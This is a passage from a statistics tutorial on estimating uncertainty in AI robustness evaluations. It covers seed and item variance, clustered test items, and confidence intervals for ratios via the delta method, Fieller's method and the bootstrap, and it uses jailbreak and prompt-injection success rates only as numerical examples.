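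Chang and colleagues measured how often each model failed to refuse each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, then correlated these rates between models. Models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.985, even with different post-training seeds. The correlation was 0.844 for models from separate pretraining runs with the same seed and 0.814 for those with different seeds, so repeating the pretraining seed did little to reproduce a model's weaknesses.

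### One model or a way of training

What to vary between runs depends on the claim. To test whether one trained sign reader is more vulnerable at night, evaluators keep the network fixed and vary the photographs and the attack's starting points. For a language model, they would also vary the sampled outputs and check the judge. To test whether sign readers trained a certain way are more vulnerable at night, evaluators also have to repeat the training, because the claim covers networks that haven't been trained yet.

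For one language model tested on N independent items with K responses to each, the variance of the average score is:

variance = (variance between items) / N + (variance between responses) / (N × K)

Suppose an attack succeeds 20% of the time on half of the items and 80% of the time on the other half. With 100 items, the standard error of the overall success rate is 5.0 points with one response per item and 3.3 points with ten. Even with unlimited responses it would be 3.0 points, because the items are a sample.

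Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the variation between items and between responses for many pairs of language models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two models with scores near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points if the models answer different sets of problems. The standard error falls to 4 points if both answer the same problems, and to 1 or 2 if evaluators also average many responses. In most of these paired comparisons, responses varied more than items did. All of Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct, so attack success rates may behave differently.

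Wang also criticizes the common shortcut of running a benchmark several times and treating the spread of the scores as the whole error. If every run uses the same items, the spread leaves out the error from choosing those items, so it's the right error only for a claim about those particular items.

Retraining is a control experiment for claims about a training method. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model with new seeds, keeping the data, settings and benchmark the same, to see how much results differ when nothing of interest has changed. They varied by about twice the usual error bar. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran a safety benchmark of 440 harmful requests five times on the same model, and separately fine-tuned models (trained them further) with five different seeds. In the most extreme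 case, a model fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed. This was the widest gap among many settings, so it overstates the usual spread.

Training doesn't always add more variation than sampling. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.3 points over three training runs of its method. Resampling the answers of fixed models gave 0.2 to 1.2 points, even though each score averaged 32 answers per problem. But three runs give only a very rough estimate, and 0.3 is compatible with a true standard deviation of anything from about 0.2 to 1.9 points.

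Evaluators of frontier models can usually support only the claim about one model. Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, and its developer can rarely afford to do so just to measure variation. Chang and colleagues cite a project that trained ten models of 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, and used about 15,000 processor-hours on each. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes that developers instead measure the variation among the last saved versions of a single training run, which takes less compute. These versions share nearly all of their training, so they may differ less than separate runs would. An outside evaluator should name the exact model version and limit the conclusion to it.

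### Robustness varies more than ordinary accuracy

Retraining matters especially for robustness, because networks with almost the same accuracy on ordinary inputs can differ widely on unusual ones. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

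McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose reliance on shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On sentences with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the copies, with a standard deviation of 17 points. An evaluator who tested only one copy could have concluded either that BERT ignores word order or that it often takes it into account. Accuracy varied less on passive sentences, such as "the senators were helped by the managers", where all the copies failed almost every time.

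D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 with different seeds and tested them on ImageNet-C at its highest severity:

| Pictures | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
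| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Many different networks fit the ordinary data equally well, and which one training produces depends on chance. Their differences appear only on inputs unlike the training data, which is why clean accuracy was a poor guide to which copies were robust.

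*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) trained an image classifier with eight seeds. Clean accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%, but accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%. Depending on the seed, the method's advantage over the listed baseline is between 1.3 and 4.7 points. All eight runs beat the baseline, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Ten networks trained to read handwritten digits had a standard deviation of 0.057 points in accuracy and 28.9 points in certified robustness, which is the share of images for which a program can prove that no change up to a given size alters the classifier's answer. The contrast is partly due to the design, because Le and Cao stopped each training run when accuracy reached 99.4%, which kept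 the accuracies close together, and the 28.9 comes from the perturbation size with the widest spread. Still, an evaluator who certified only one of these networks would have learned little about the robustness of the other nine.

Le and Cao argue that training ten networks and using the best amounts to tuning the seed on the test data, even though a certificate applies to a particular network. The best of ten scores is partly luck, so the developer should measure the chosen network again on new images.

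The drop from clean accuracy to accuracy under attack can vary more between runs than either score. In *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025), five image classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.27 points in clean accuracy and 0.15 points in accuracy under attack. Runs with higher clean accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under attack, with a correlation of about −0.97, so the drops had a standard deviation of 0.42 points. Evaluators should calculate the drop for each run and then take the standard deviation of the drops, because it can't be calculated from the two published standard deviations alone.

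### Why more test items cannot replace more runs

Suppose evaluators train R networks with different seeds and test each on its own m photographs. Let σ_run be the standard deviation between the networks' true drops, those they would show on unlimited photographs. Let σ_item be the standard deviation of the drop on single photographs for one network. The variance of the average drop is then:

variance = σ_run² / R + σ_item² / (R × m)

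Adding photographs shrinks only the second term. For example, noise costs the sign reader 5 points by day. If it only turns right answers into wrong ones, σ_item² is 0.05 × 0.95, which gives a σ_item of 21.8 points. With a σ_run of 2 points, the standard errors are:

| Networks | Photographs per network | Total tests | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.12 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.01 points |
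| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.00 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.94 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.67 points |

Ten networks with 100 photographs each give a better estimate than one network with a million.

The formula assumes new photographs for each network. Evaluators usually test all networks on the same photographs, so a test set that happens to be hard raises the drop in every run. This shared error shrinks with more photographs but not with more networks. If all ten networks share 1,000 photographs, the standard error lies between 0.67 and 0.94 points, depending on how much their failures overlap. The spread between runs does not include the shared error, so evaluators have to estimate it by resampling the photographs.

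*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separated the two kinds of variation for two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 points over all possible sentences of that kind. The larger model's was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 over all sentences. A larger test set would therefore have made the smaller model's scores much more consistent, but would hardly have helped with the larger one.

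A rougher check is to split the test items in half. If networks really differ, those that do well on one half should also do well on the other. When Le and Cao split their 100 images this way, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966 for the digit networks. For networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars, it fell as low as 0.311, which Le and Cao interpret as a sign that robustness on one test set may not carry over to another. A simpler explanation is chance, since independent errors on 100 images can produce a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the Mars networks had one of 4.9 to 6.3 at five of the six perturbation sizes. Le and Cao doubt that more test data would help, which is probably right for the digits but may be wrong for most of the Mars results.

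The same logic applies to stages of training. Chang and colleagues pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets and post-trained each model with two seeds, for 150 models in total. The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in average vulnerability, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, though the intervals around these shares are wide. Estimating a dataset's average vulnerability from one model gave a standard error of 3.44 points, and using three models from separate pretraining runs reduced it to 1.99. Post-training takes much less compute to repeat, but if these shares are right, even unlimited post-training seeds on one pretrained model would leave an error of about 2.7 points.

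Bouthillier and colleagues recommend changing as many sources of variation as possible in every run. If ten runs share one data split, the effect of that split does not average out. Changing one source at a time is useful for finding out where the variation comes from, but it gives a worse estimate of the average than changing them all together.

### Paired seeds

Testing the same networks in both conditions can reduce the number of runs. If a network that is unusually fragile by day is also unusually fragile at night, its two drops rise together and much of the variation cancels in the ratio. Suppose both true drops are δ, both have a run-to-run standard deviation of σ, and their correlation is r. With n runs:

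variance of the logarithm of the ratio ≈ 2σ² × (1 − r) / (n × δ²)

A correlation of 0.5 between two accuracy drops from the same network halves the variance, the same reduction as doubling the number of runs. Evaluators should calculate the correlation from their own data, because such drops are not always closely related. In D'Amour and colleagues' study, a copy's accuracy on one kind of corrupted image was a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

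When each condition needs its own model, as in Baviskar's credit study, evaluators may use seed 1 for the first calm and the first stressed model, seed 2 for the second pair, and so on. Sharing seeds this way is harmless, but Chang and colleagues' results suggest it gains little. Sharing only the starting values or only the data order did not make their models detectably more alike. The two models in a pair also learn from different data, so r is probably close to zero.

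### Clustered items

The formulas so far treat test items as independent, but many test sets contain groups of related items. Of Chang and colleagues' prompts, 1,212 combined one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates, so each template appeared about 13 times. If a model resists a template once, it will probably resist it again, and the second prompt adds less information than a prompt with a new template would. For clusters of k items whose outcomes have a correlation of r within a cluster:

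effective number of items = (number of items) / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With k = 13.3 and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,212 prompts are equivalent to about 350 independent ones, so the true standard error is almost twice what the usual formula gives. If every template either always worked or never did, the prompts would be equivalent to 91 independent ones. Prompts are also clustered by request, which reduces the effective number further.

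ASPI's 728 scenarios are also clustered by user task and by attacker goal. Evaluators can account for this by resampling whole clusters, such as all scenarios with the same attacker goal, instead of individual scenarios. Wang refers readers to Miller's correction for clustered items but doesn't apply it.

The right way to cluster the data depends on the claim. A thousand loans from one crisis may be nearly independent if the claim is about lending in that crisis, but they are a single cluster if the claim is about crises in general.

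### How many runs a ratio needs

Suppose the evaluators want to know an amplification ratio to within a factor of 1.5, so that a measured ratio of 1 would have a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.5. The run-to-run standard deviation is 2 points in each condition's drop, the true ratio is near 1, and the runs in the two conditions are independent. The required number of runs per condition, n, follows in four steps:

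1. On the logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.5 in either direction is a distance of ln 1.5 = 0.405.
2. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the standard error of the logarithm may be at most 0.405 / 1.96 = 0.207.
3. Each average drop has a standard error of 2 / √n points. With a ratio near 1, both drops are about equal to the baseline drop b, so the standard error of the logarithm is √2 × 2 / (b × √n).
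4. Setting this equal to 0.207 and solving for n gives n = 187 / b².

A baseline drop of 4.5 points requires about 10 runs per condition (n = 9.2), while a drop of 1 point requires 187. In both cases the average baseline drop is about seven standard errors from zero, which is enough for the approximation in step 3.

A standard deviation of 2 points in the drop is realistic for AI agents. If single scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, as Bjarnason and colleagues found, the drop between two independent scores has one of about 2.1. Other systems may need far fewer runs, because the number needed depends on the standard deviation as a share of the baseline drop. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 56 points with a standard deviation of 2.4, so even one run per condition would determine a ratio near 1 to within a factor of about 1.13.

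The value 1.96 assumes that the evaluators know the standard deviation. In practice they estimate it from the same few runs, and they need a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, which allows for that extra uncertainty. With equal numbers of independent runs in the two conditions and similar spreads, the degrees of freedom are 2n − 2. For a baseline drop of 4.5 points:

| Runs per condition | t-value | Factor using 1.96 | Factor using the t-value |
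|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.52 |
| 11 | 2.09 | 1.45 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 2.02 | 1.32 | 1.33 |

Using the t-value raises the number of runs needed from 10 to 11. With 3 runs, a common number in machine learning, a measured ratio of 2 would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from 0.7 to 5.5. A paired analysis has a larger t-value because it has only n − 1 degrees of freedom, so with 10 runs it helps only if the correlation within pairs is above about 0.14. With a correlation of 0.5, 8 paired runs would be enough.

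The calculation treats 2 points as the total variation between runs. If all runs use the same test items, those items add further error that more runs cannot remove.

Few evaluators can do 187 runs per condition. With 10 runs and a baseline drop of 1 point, the ratio would be almost useless, because the baseline drop would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero. The same runs would still give the difference in drops to within 1.9 points.

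Evaluators can estimate the standard deviation from a pilot. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* treats its first release as a pilot, and its developers plan to use the measured contribution of each source of variation to decide what the next release should sample more widely. But a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If five runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the true value could plausibly be between 1.2 and 5.7. For a baseline drop of 4.5 points, the required number of runs per condition would then be between 4 and 77, even before the adjustment for t-values.

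## Calculating a confidence interval for the ratio

After the last run, evaluators have the estimated average drops for the comparison and baseline conditions, denoted C and B as before, and their standard errors, s_C and s_B. If the two conditions share test items or trained models, evaluators also need s_CB, the covariance between C and B. This covariance is zero if the drops are independent. The estimated ratio is R = C / B, and all intervals are 95% confidence intervals unless stated otherwise.

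### The delta method, plain and on the logarithm

The delta method uses the approximate relative standard error from the discussion of small baseline drops, with the covariance included:

e = √[(s_C / C)² + (s_B / B)² − 2 × s_CB / (C × B)]

The interval is R ± 1.96 × e × |R|. Suppose the comparison drop is 6 points with a standard error of 1.5, the baseline drop is 4 points with a standard error of 1, and the two are independent. Then R is 1.5 and e is 0.354, so the interval runs from 0.46 to 2.54.

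This interval is symmetric around 1.5, although the distribution of an estimated ratio has a longer tail above than below. The interval also depends on which condition is the reference. Dividing 4 by 6 instead of 6 by 4 gives a ratio of 0.67, with an interval from 0.20 to 1.13. Inverting those limits to get the ratio of the comparison drop to the baseline drop gives an interval from 0.89 to 4.88, which is very different from the original one.

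Applying the delta method to the logarithm of the ratio solves both problems. The standard error of ln R is also about e, so the limits on the logarithmic scale are ln R ± 1.96 × e. Converted back, they are:

R / exp(1.96 × e) and R × exp(1.96 × e)

In the example, exp(1.96 × 0.354) is 2.00, so the interval is 0.75 to 3.00. Swapping the conditions gives an interval whose endpoints are exactly the reciprocals of these. The method requires both drops to be positive, because a negative ratio has no logarithm. Both versions assume that the estimate (R or ln R) is roughly normally distributed, which requires a baseline drop several standard errors from zero.

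A common shortcut is to divide the comparison drop and its standard error by the baseline drop, as if the baseline drop had no error. Franz found this method in several psychology studies and advises against it. In the example, the shortcut gives an interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.2, which is too narrow.

### Covariance when the conditions share something

When both conditions contain the same N items, each item has a drop in each condition. For right and wrong answers, an item's drop is 1 if the perturbation turned a right answer into a wrong one, 0 if it changed nothing, and −1 if it turned a wrong answer into a right one. If c_i and b_i are the comparison drop and baseline drop of item i, then:

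s_CB = Σ (c_i − C) × (b_i − B) / [N × (N − 1)]

When the conditions share trained models, the same formula applies with runs in place of items. Medical statisticians have the same problem when comparing two diagnostic tests on the same patients, and *Comparison of the likelihood ratios of two diagnostic tests* (2024) includes the covariance in both the delta method and Fieller's method.

The covariance can change the width of the interval a lot. If the two drops in the example have a correlation of 0.5, s_CB is 0.5 × 1.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the logarithmic interval shrinks from 0.75–3.00 to 0.92–2.45. Ignoring a positive covariance makes the interval too wide.

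Drops can also share a measurement, as when evaluators measure clean performance once and subtract two different attacked scores from it. A clean score that is too high by chance then makes both drops too large. If the three scores are independent, the covariance of the drops equals the variance of the clean score. *Gas-surface scattering and collisional feedback in rarefied hypersonic flow* (2026), a fluid dynamics paper, handles a ratio of two differences this way and checks its delta-method intervals against Fieller's.

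### Fieller's method

Fieller's method avoids dividing by the baseline drop. It tests every possible value of the true ratio, and the confidence interval consists of the values that are consistent with the data.

Let θ be a candidate for the true ratio. If θ is correct, the true comparison drop equals θ times the true baseline drop, so C − θB should differ from zero only by chance. The variance of C − θB is s_C² − 2θ × s_CB + θ² × s_B². The method therefore keeps θ if:

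(C − θB)² ≤ 1.96² × (s_C² − 2θ × s_CB + θ² × s_B²)

With drops of C = 6 and B = 4 and no covariance, a ratio of θ = 1 gives C − θB = 2 with a standard error of 1.80, which is well within chance variation from zero. A ratio of θ = 4 gives −10 with a standard error of 4.27, which is 2.3 standard errors from zero, so the method rejects 4.

Nobody has to try the candidates one by one, because the condition is a quadratic inequality in θ. Calculate:

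- a = B² − 1.96² × s_B²
- h = C × B − 1.96² × s_CB
- k = C² − 1.96² × s_C²
- D = h² − a × k

The inequality is then aθ² − 2hθ + k ≤ 0, and its solution depends on the signs of a and D:

- If a is positive, the set is the interval from (h − √D) / a to (h + √D) / a.
- If a is negative and D is positive, the set contains everything except the values between (h − √D) / a and (h + √D) / a.
- If a and D are both negative, the set contains every number.

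The sign of *a* depends only on the baseline drop, *B*. It is positive when *B* is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If *B* is closer to zero than that, no improvement in the comparison condition can make *a* positive.

Fieller's method assumes that the two estimated drops are jointly normal, which is usually a good approximation for averages over many items, but it assumes nothing about the size of the true baseline drop. With n paired runs, evaluators should replace 1.96 with the value from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (Von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) proves that the coverage is then exact for normally distributed pairs. If the drops and standard errors in the example came from 10 paired runs, the Fieller interval would be 0.59 to 3.82. If they came from 3 runs, the t-value would be 4.30, and a baseline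 drop of 4 standard errors would be too small to give a finite interval.

A published paper may report only a separate confidence interval for each drop. Von Luxburg and Franz show that if each interval has 97.5% confidence, dividing one by the other gives an interval for the ratio with at least 95% confidence. In the example, the two intervals are 2.64 to 9.36 and 1.76 to 6.24, so the interval for the ratio runs from 2.64 / 6.24 = 0.42 to 9.36 / 1.76 = 5.3. This is much wider than necessary, but calculating it doesn't require the covariance between the drops.

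### Three worked cases

The table shows the results of applying the formulas to three pairs of independent drops. In each pair, the standard error is 1.5 for the comparison drop and 1 for the baseline drop.

| Drops | a | h | k | D | Fieller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 12.16 | 24.0 | 27.36 | 243.4 | 0.69 to 3.26 |
| 6 and 1.5 | −1.59 | 9.0 | 27.36 | 124.5 | above 1.36 or below −12.7 |
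| 2.5 and 1 | −2.84 | 2.5 | −2.39 | −0.55 | every value |

For drops of 6 and 4, the square root of D is 15.60, so the limits are (24 − 15.60) / 12.16 = 0.69 and (24 + 15.60) / 12.16 = 3.26. For drops of 6 and 1.5, the square root is 11.16, and the same formulas give 1.36 and −12.7. Because a is negative in this case, the confidence set excludes the values between −12.7 and 1.36 and includes those outside.

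Franz explains these results on the same graph as before, with the baseline drop on the horizontal axis and the ratio as a slope. He draws an ellipse around the data point, extending 1.96 standard errors in each direction. The Fieller set consists of the slopes of all lines through the origin that touch or cross the ellipse.

With drops of 6 and 4, the ellipse covers baseline drops from 2.04 to 5.96, so it lies entirely to the right of the vertical axis. The lines that cross it form a wedge whose edges have slopes of 0.69 and 3.26.

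With drops of 6 and 1.5, the ellipse covers baseline drops from −0.46 to 3.46, so it crosses the vertical axis. The lines that pass through the ellipse start at one edge with a slope of 1.36 and get steeper until one is vertical. Past the vertical, the slopes are negative. They are very large in magnitude at first, then shrink in magnitude until they reach −12.7 at the other edge. The set therefore looks like two unrelated pieces, although on the graph it is a single wedge.

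With drops of 2.5 and 1, the ellipse contains the origin, so every line through the origin crosses it. Neither drop is clearly different from zero, and if both are zero, the ratio could take any value. For independent drops, the origin is inside the ellipse when (C / s_C)² + (B / s_B)² is below 1.96². Here it is only just inside, with a sum of 3.78 against a limit of 3.84. Lowering the confidence level to 90% would exclude the ratios between −2.96 and 0.03, but the set would still include 1, 10 and 1,000.

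The Fieller set has 95% coverage even though the ellipse contains the true pair of drops only about 85% of the time, because the set covers the true ratio whenever the line through the origin and the true point crosses the ellipse. Von Luxburg and Franz prove this by projecting the ellipse along that line. The projection has the width of an ordinary 95% interval for a single quantity, C − θB, whose true value is zero.

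The set for drops of 6 and 1.5 is useful even though it includes negative ratios. All the comparison drops in the ellipse are positive, so a negative ratio means that the perturbation slightly improves performance in the reference condition and harms it in the comparison condition. That would be a stronger contrast than a large positive ratio. If the evaluators are sure that the perturbation never helps, they can discard the negative values and report that the ratio is at least 1.36, with no upper limit.

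The other methods do worse on the same data:

| Drops | Delta method | Delta method on the logarithm | Fieller set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0.46 to 2.54 | 0.75 to 3.00 | 0.69 to 3.26 |
| 6 and 1.5 | −1.58 to 9.58 | 0.99 to 16.1 | above 1.36 or below −12.7 |
| 2.5 and 1 | −3.21 to 8.21 | 0.25 to 24.6 | every value |

For drops of 6 and 1.5, both finite intervals include 1, even though the drops differ by 2.5 standard errors. A Fieller set avoids this contradiction because it contains 1 exactly when an ordinary test finds no significant difference between the drops. The finite intervals' upper limits, 9.58 and 16.1, are also too low, because the data are consistent with a baseline drop close to zero and therefore with a ratio of 100.

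A finite Fieller interval can also be far wider than the alternatives. Franz recalculated a ratio with a barely significant denominator from a 2002 study by Pang, Gao and Wu. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while every other method gave one below 10.

### Why a valid method must sometimes set no limit

Some methods always return a finite interval rather than an unbounded set, but none can guarantee coverage if the true baseline drop may be arbitrarily close to zero.

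Suppose the true comparison drop is 6 points and the true baseline drop is 0.006 points, so the true ratio is 1,000. If the baseline's standard error is 1 point, no experiment could distinguish this baseline drop from one of 0.00006, which gives a ratio of 100,000, or one of −0.00006, which gives −100,000. A method with 95% coverage must include the true ratio 95% of the time in each case, and because the data look alike in all three, it must include each of the three ratios in about 95% of its sets. A method that always returns finite limits can't have 95% coverage for every baseline drop. However high its upper limits tend to be, some ratio lies above nearly all of them, and a baseline drop close enough to zero makes that ratio the true one.

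Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved a result of this kind for a group of models with the same difficulty. Dufour (1997), in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models*, extended it to many others, including ratios of regression coefficients. He shows that any method that always gives finite sets has a worst-case coverage of zero, whatever its stated level, even if it uses corrected standard errors or the bootstrap. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, point out that the minimum coverage is zero at any fixed sample size, however large, because a true value can always be closer to zero than that sample can detect.

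Dufour's results also imply that when the true baseline drop is zero, any valid 95% method must return an unbounded set at least 95% of the time. Fieller's method does so exactly 95% of the time, the minimum possible, because the estimated drop lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero that often.

A simplified case shows how fast the delta method deteriorates. Suppose the evaluators know the comparison drop exactly, so all the error is in the baseline drop. If b is the true baseline drop, the delta interval covers the true ratio when |B − b| × |B| is at most 1.96 × s_B × b. With a normally distributed B, this gives the following rates:

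| True baseline drop, in standard errors | Delta interval covers the ratio | Fieller set covers the ratio | Fieller set is unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 94% | 95% | practically never |
| 4 | 93% | 95% | 2% |
| 2 | 89% | 95% | 48% |
| 1 | 81% | 95% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 95% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 95% | 95% |

When the baseline drop is 4 standard errors from zero, the delta method's coverage is only slightly below the nominal level, and even at 2 standard errors its interval contains the true ratio 89% of the time. The theorem is about the worst case, so it isn't a reason to avoid finite intervals when the baseline drop is safely large. Franz makes the same exception.

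### Coverage in simulations

Derumigny and colleagues measured the coverage of the delta method's 95% intervals on artificial data with a known ratio. Individual observations of the numerator and denominator were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The numerator had a mean of 1, and the denominator had a mean between 0.01 and 0.75. For each combination of denominator mean and sample size, they drew 5,000 samples and counted how many of the intervals contained the true ratio.

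Coverage was lower the closer the denominator's mean was to zero. With a mean of 0.01, coverage came close to 95% only above 300,000 observations. At that sample size the standard error is 0.0018, so the denominator is about 5.5 standard errors from zero. A denominator with a mean of 0.75 is that many standard errors from zero with only 53 observations. Sample size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an interval is reliable.

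They also let the denominator's mean shrink as the sample grew. Coverage never reached 95%, however large the sample, when the mean shrank at the same rate as its standard error, and seemed to fall towards zero when the mean shrank faster. Something similar could happen in robustness testing if developers keep making systems more robust in the reference condition and evaluators enlarge their test sets only enough for the standard error to shrink as fast as the mean.

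For practical use, Derumigny and colleagues propose a minimum sample size of 2V / (α × E²), where E and V are the mean and variance of single observations of the denominator, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. In terms of the baseline drop, the rule is:

B / s_B ≥ √(2 / α)

This threshold is 6.3 standard errors for 95% confidence and 4.5 for 90%. In most of their simulations, the delta method's coverage was close to its stated level once the denominator was about this far from zero. The rule was too lenient for exponentially distributed data, which are strongly skewed. For these data, coverage reached the stated level only at around 150 observations, when the denominator was about 12 standard errors from zero.

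If the denominator is a share, such as an attack success rate, 6.3 standard errors correspond to about 40 successes. Derumigny and colleagues applied their rule to the proportion of women among high earners, using 204,246 records from the French labor survey. Under the rule, the delta method became inadvisable at monthly wages a little above 20,000 euros. In the data, 44 people earned more than 20,000 euros. At very high wages, the lower confidence limit for the proportion of women fell below zero.

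By the same rule, the attack success rates in ASPI allow a reliable delta interval for only one of the four agents compared earlier, Kimi K2.5. About 81 attacks succeeded against it during execution, compared with 16 against Gemini 3 Flash, 13 against o3 and 8 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three most striking ratios in that comparison therefore have the least reliable denominators.

The simulations also included the percentile bootstrap, whose coverage was closer to 95% than the delta method's at moderate sample sizes. But no method can guarantee 95% coverage with a finite interval in every case. Suppose evaluators know only that the true denominator is at least a certain number of standard errors from zero, and assume nothing about the shape of the data. Restated in these terms, Derumigny and colleagues' theorems imply that a finite interval with guaranteed 95% coverage exists if that number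 is above 6.3. If it is below about 1.7, no such interval exists, because some data that meet the condition produce an estimated denominator of exactly zero more than 5% of the time. The theorems don't settle the cases in between.

### Resampling runs, then items

The bootstrap replaces formulas for the standard errors with simulated repetitions of the experiment. Which sources of variation to resample depends on the claim, as with the choice of what to repeat. For a claim about a way of training, the procedure is:

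1. From the n runs, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. If each trained model was tested in both conditions, keep its two sets of results together. If each condition has its own models, draw from each condition separately.
2. Within every drawn run, draw test items with replacement. Keep an item's clean and perturbed results together, and its results in both conditions if it appears in both. If all runs used the same items, draw one list of items and apply it to every run.
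3. Calculate the two average drops.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 at least 2,000 times.

Keeping shared results together during resampling preserves the correlation between the two drops, so there is no need to calculate their covariance. The percentile method takes the ratio of the drops in every repetition and uses the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios as the limits of the 95% confidence interval.

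This works when the baseline drop is safely large, but the interval is always finite, so Gleser and Hwang's objection applies. For drops of 6 and 1.5, with normally distributed resampling, the percentile interval runs from about −26 to 35. It includes 0 and 1, which the data contradict, and excludes 50, which they do not. Hwang (1995), in *Fieller's Problems and Resampling Techniques*, proposed a version without this defect. In every repetition, it uses the resampled drops C* and B* and their standard errors to calculate:

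T* = (C* − R × B*) / (standard error of C* − R × B*)

R is the ratio from the original data. The evaluators find the value q that the absolute value of T* stays below in 95% of repetitions, then use q instead of 1.96 in Fieller's quadratic. The resulting confidence set can be unbounded, and q adapts to data that aren't normal. Von Luxburg and Franz recommend a single q because separate limits for positive and negative T* can produce a set that is unbounded on only one side.

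Von Luxburg and Franz compared Hwang's bootstrap with Fieller's method on samples of 20, 100 and 1,000 pairs. For normal and for strongly skewed data the two were about equally accurate, but Fieller's coverage tended to be slightly too high and Hwang's slightly too low, so they prefer Fieller's method. When extreme outliers were so common that the variance was infinite, both methods' 90% intervals covered the true ratio less than 20% of the time. Von Luxburg and Franz's own method, which bootstraps an interval for each drop and divides the two, covered it more than 70% of the time. Accuracy and attack success rates cannot have infinite variance, because every item scores 0 or 1. But squared forecasting errors, as in SensorFault-Bench, can have very extreme outliers.

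The bootstrap is least reliable with few runs. Three runs allow only 10 different resamples, and one draw in nine consists of the same run three times. The variance between resampled runs is also a third too small on average. Franz found coverage slightly below the stated level with fewer than 15 pairs, even for Hwang's version.

Resampling items within runs has the opposite effect when each run has its own items, making the standard error too large. The differences between runs already include the chance differences between their items, and step 2 adds those again. In the earlier example of 10 networks tested on 100 photographs each, the true standard error of the average drop was 0.94 points, but the two-step bootstrap would give about 1.12. With 1,000 photographs each, the two errors nearly cancel. Evaluators with many runs and few items per run can skip step 2, unless all runs share the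 same items.

The bootstrap also works poorly for rates near 0% or 100%. If an attack never succeeded in the reference condition, it never succeeds in any resample either, so the bootstrap interval for that rate has zero width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tested intervals for single rates and found that the percentile bootstrap rarely reached 95% coverage when the true rate was 95%. A bootstrap with pseudo-counts (small artificial counts added to the data) kept coverage at or above 95%. The percentile bootstrap is likely to have similar problems with the denominator of the ratio when the baseline attack success rate is low.

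### Are unbounded sets useless?

A client who pays for a robustness test may reasonably question its value if the result is that the amplification ratio could be any number. Von Luxburg and Franz acknowledge that practitioners often avoid Fieller's method because its sets look so strange, and there is no way to draw an infinite error bar in a report.

Tsao (1998) found it unjustifiable to publish the ratio only when its Fieller interval is finite, because under some conditions the minimum coverage among the published intervals is zero. In the simplified case where the comparison drop is known, finite Fieller intervals cover the true ratio 84% of the time when the true baseline drop is 1 standard error, 60% when it is 0.5, and 13% when it is 0.1. Coverage is low because, when the true baseline drop is this small, a finite interval appears mostly when chance has made the drop look much larger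 than it is, and then the published ratio is too small.

It is better to tell the client that the unbounded set accurately reflects the data. With drops of 2.5 and 1 and standard errors of 1.5 and 1, the experiment did not determine the ratio, and a finite interval such as 0.25 to 24.6 would have hidden this. When the set excludes nothing, it is certain to contain the ratio, so Tsao and Hwang suggested in 1998 that researchers report 100% confidence in that case instead of 95%.

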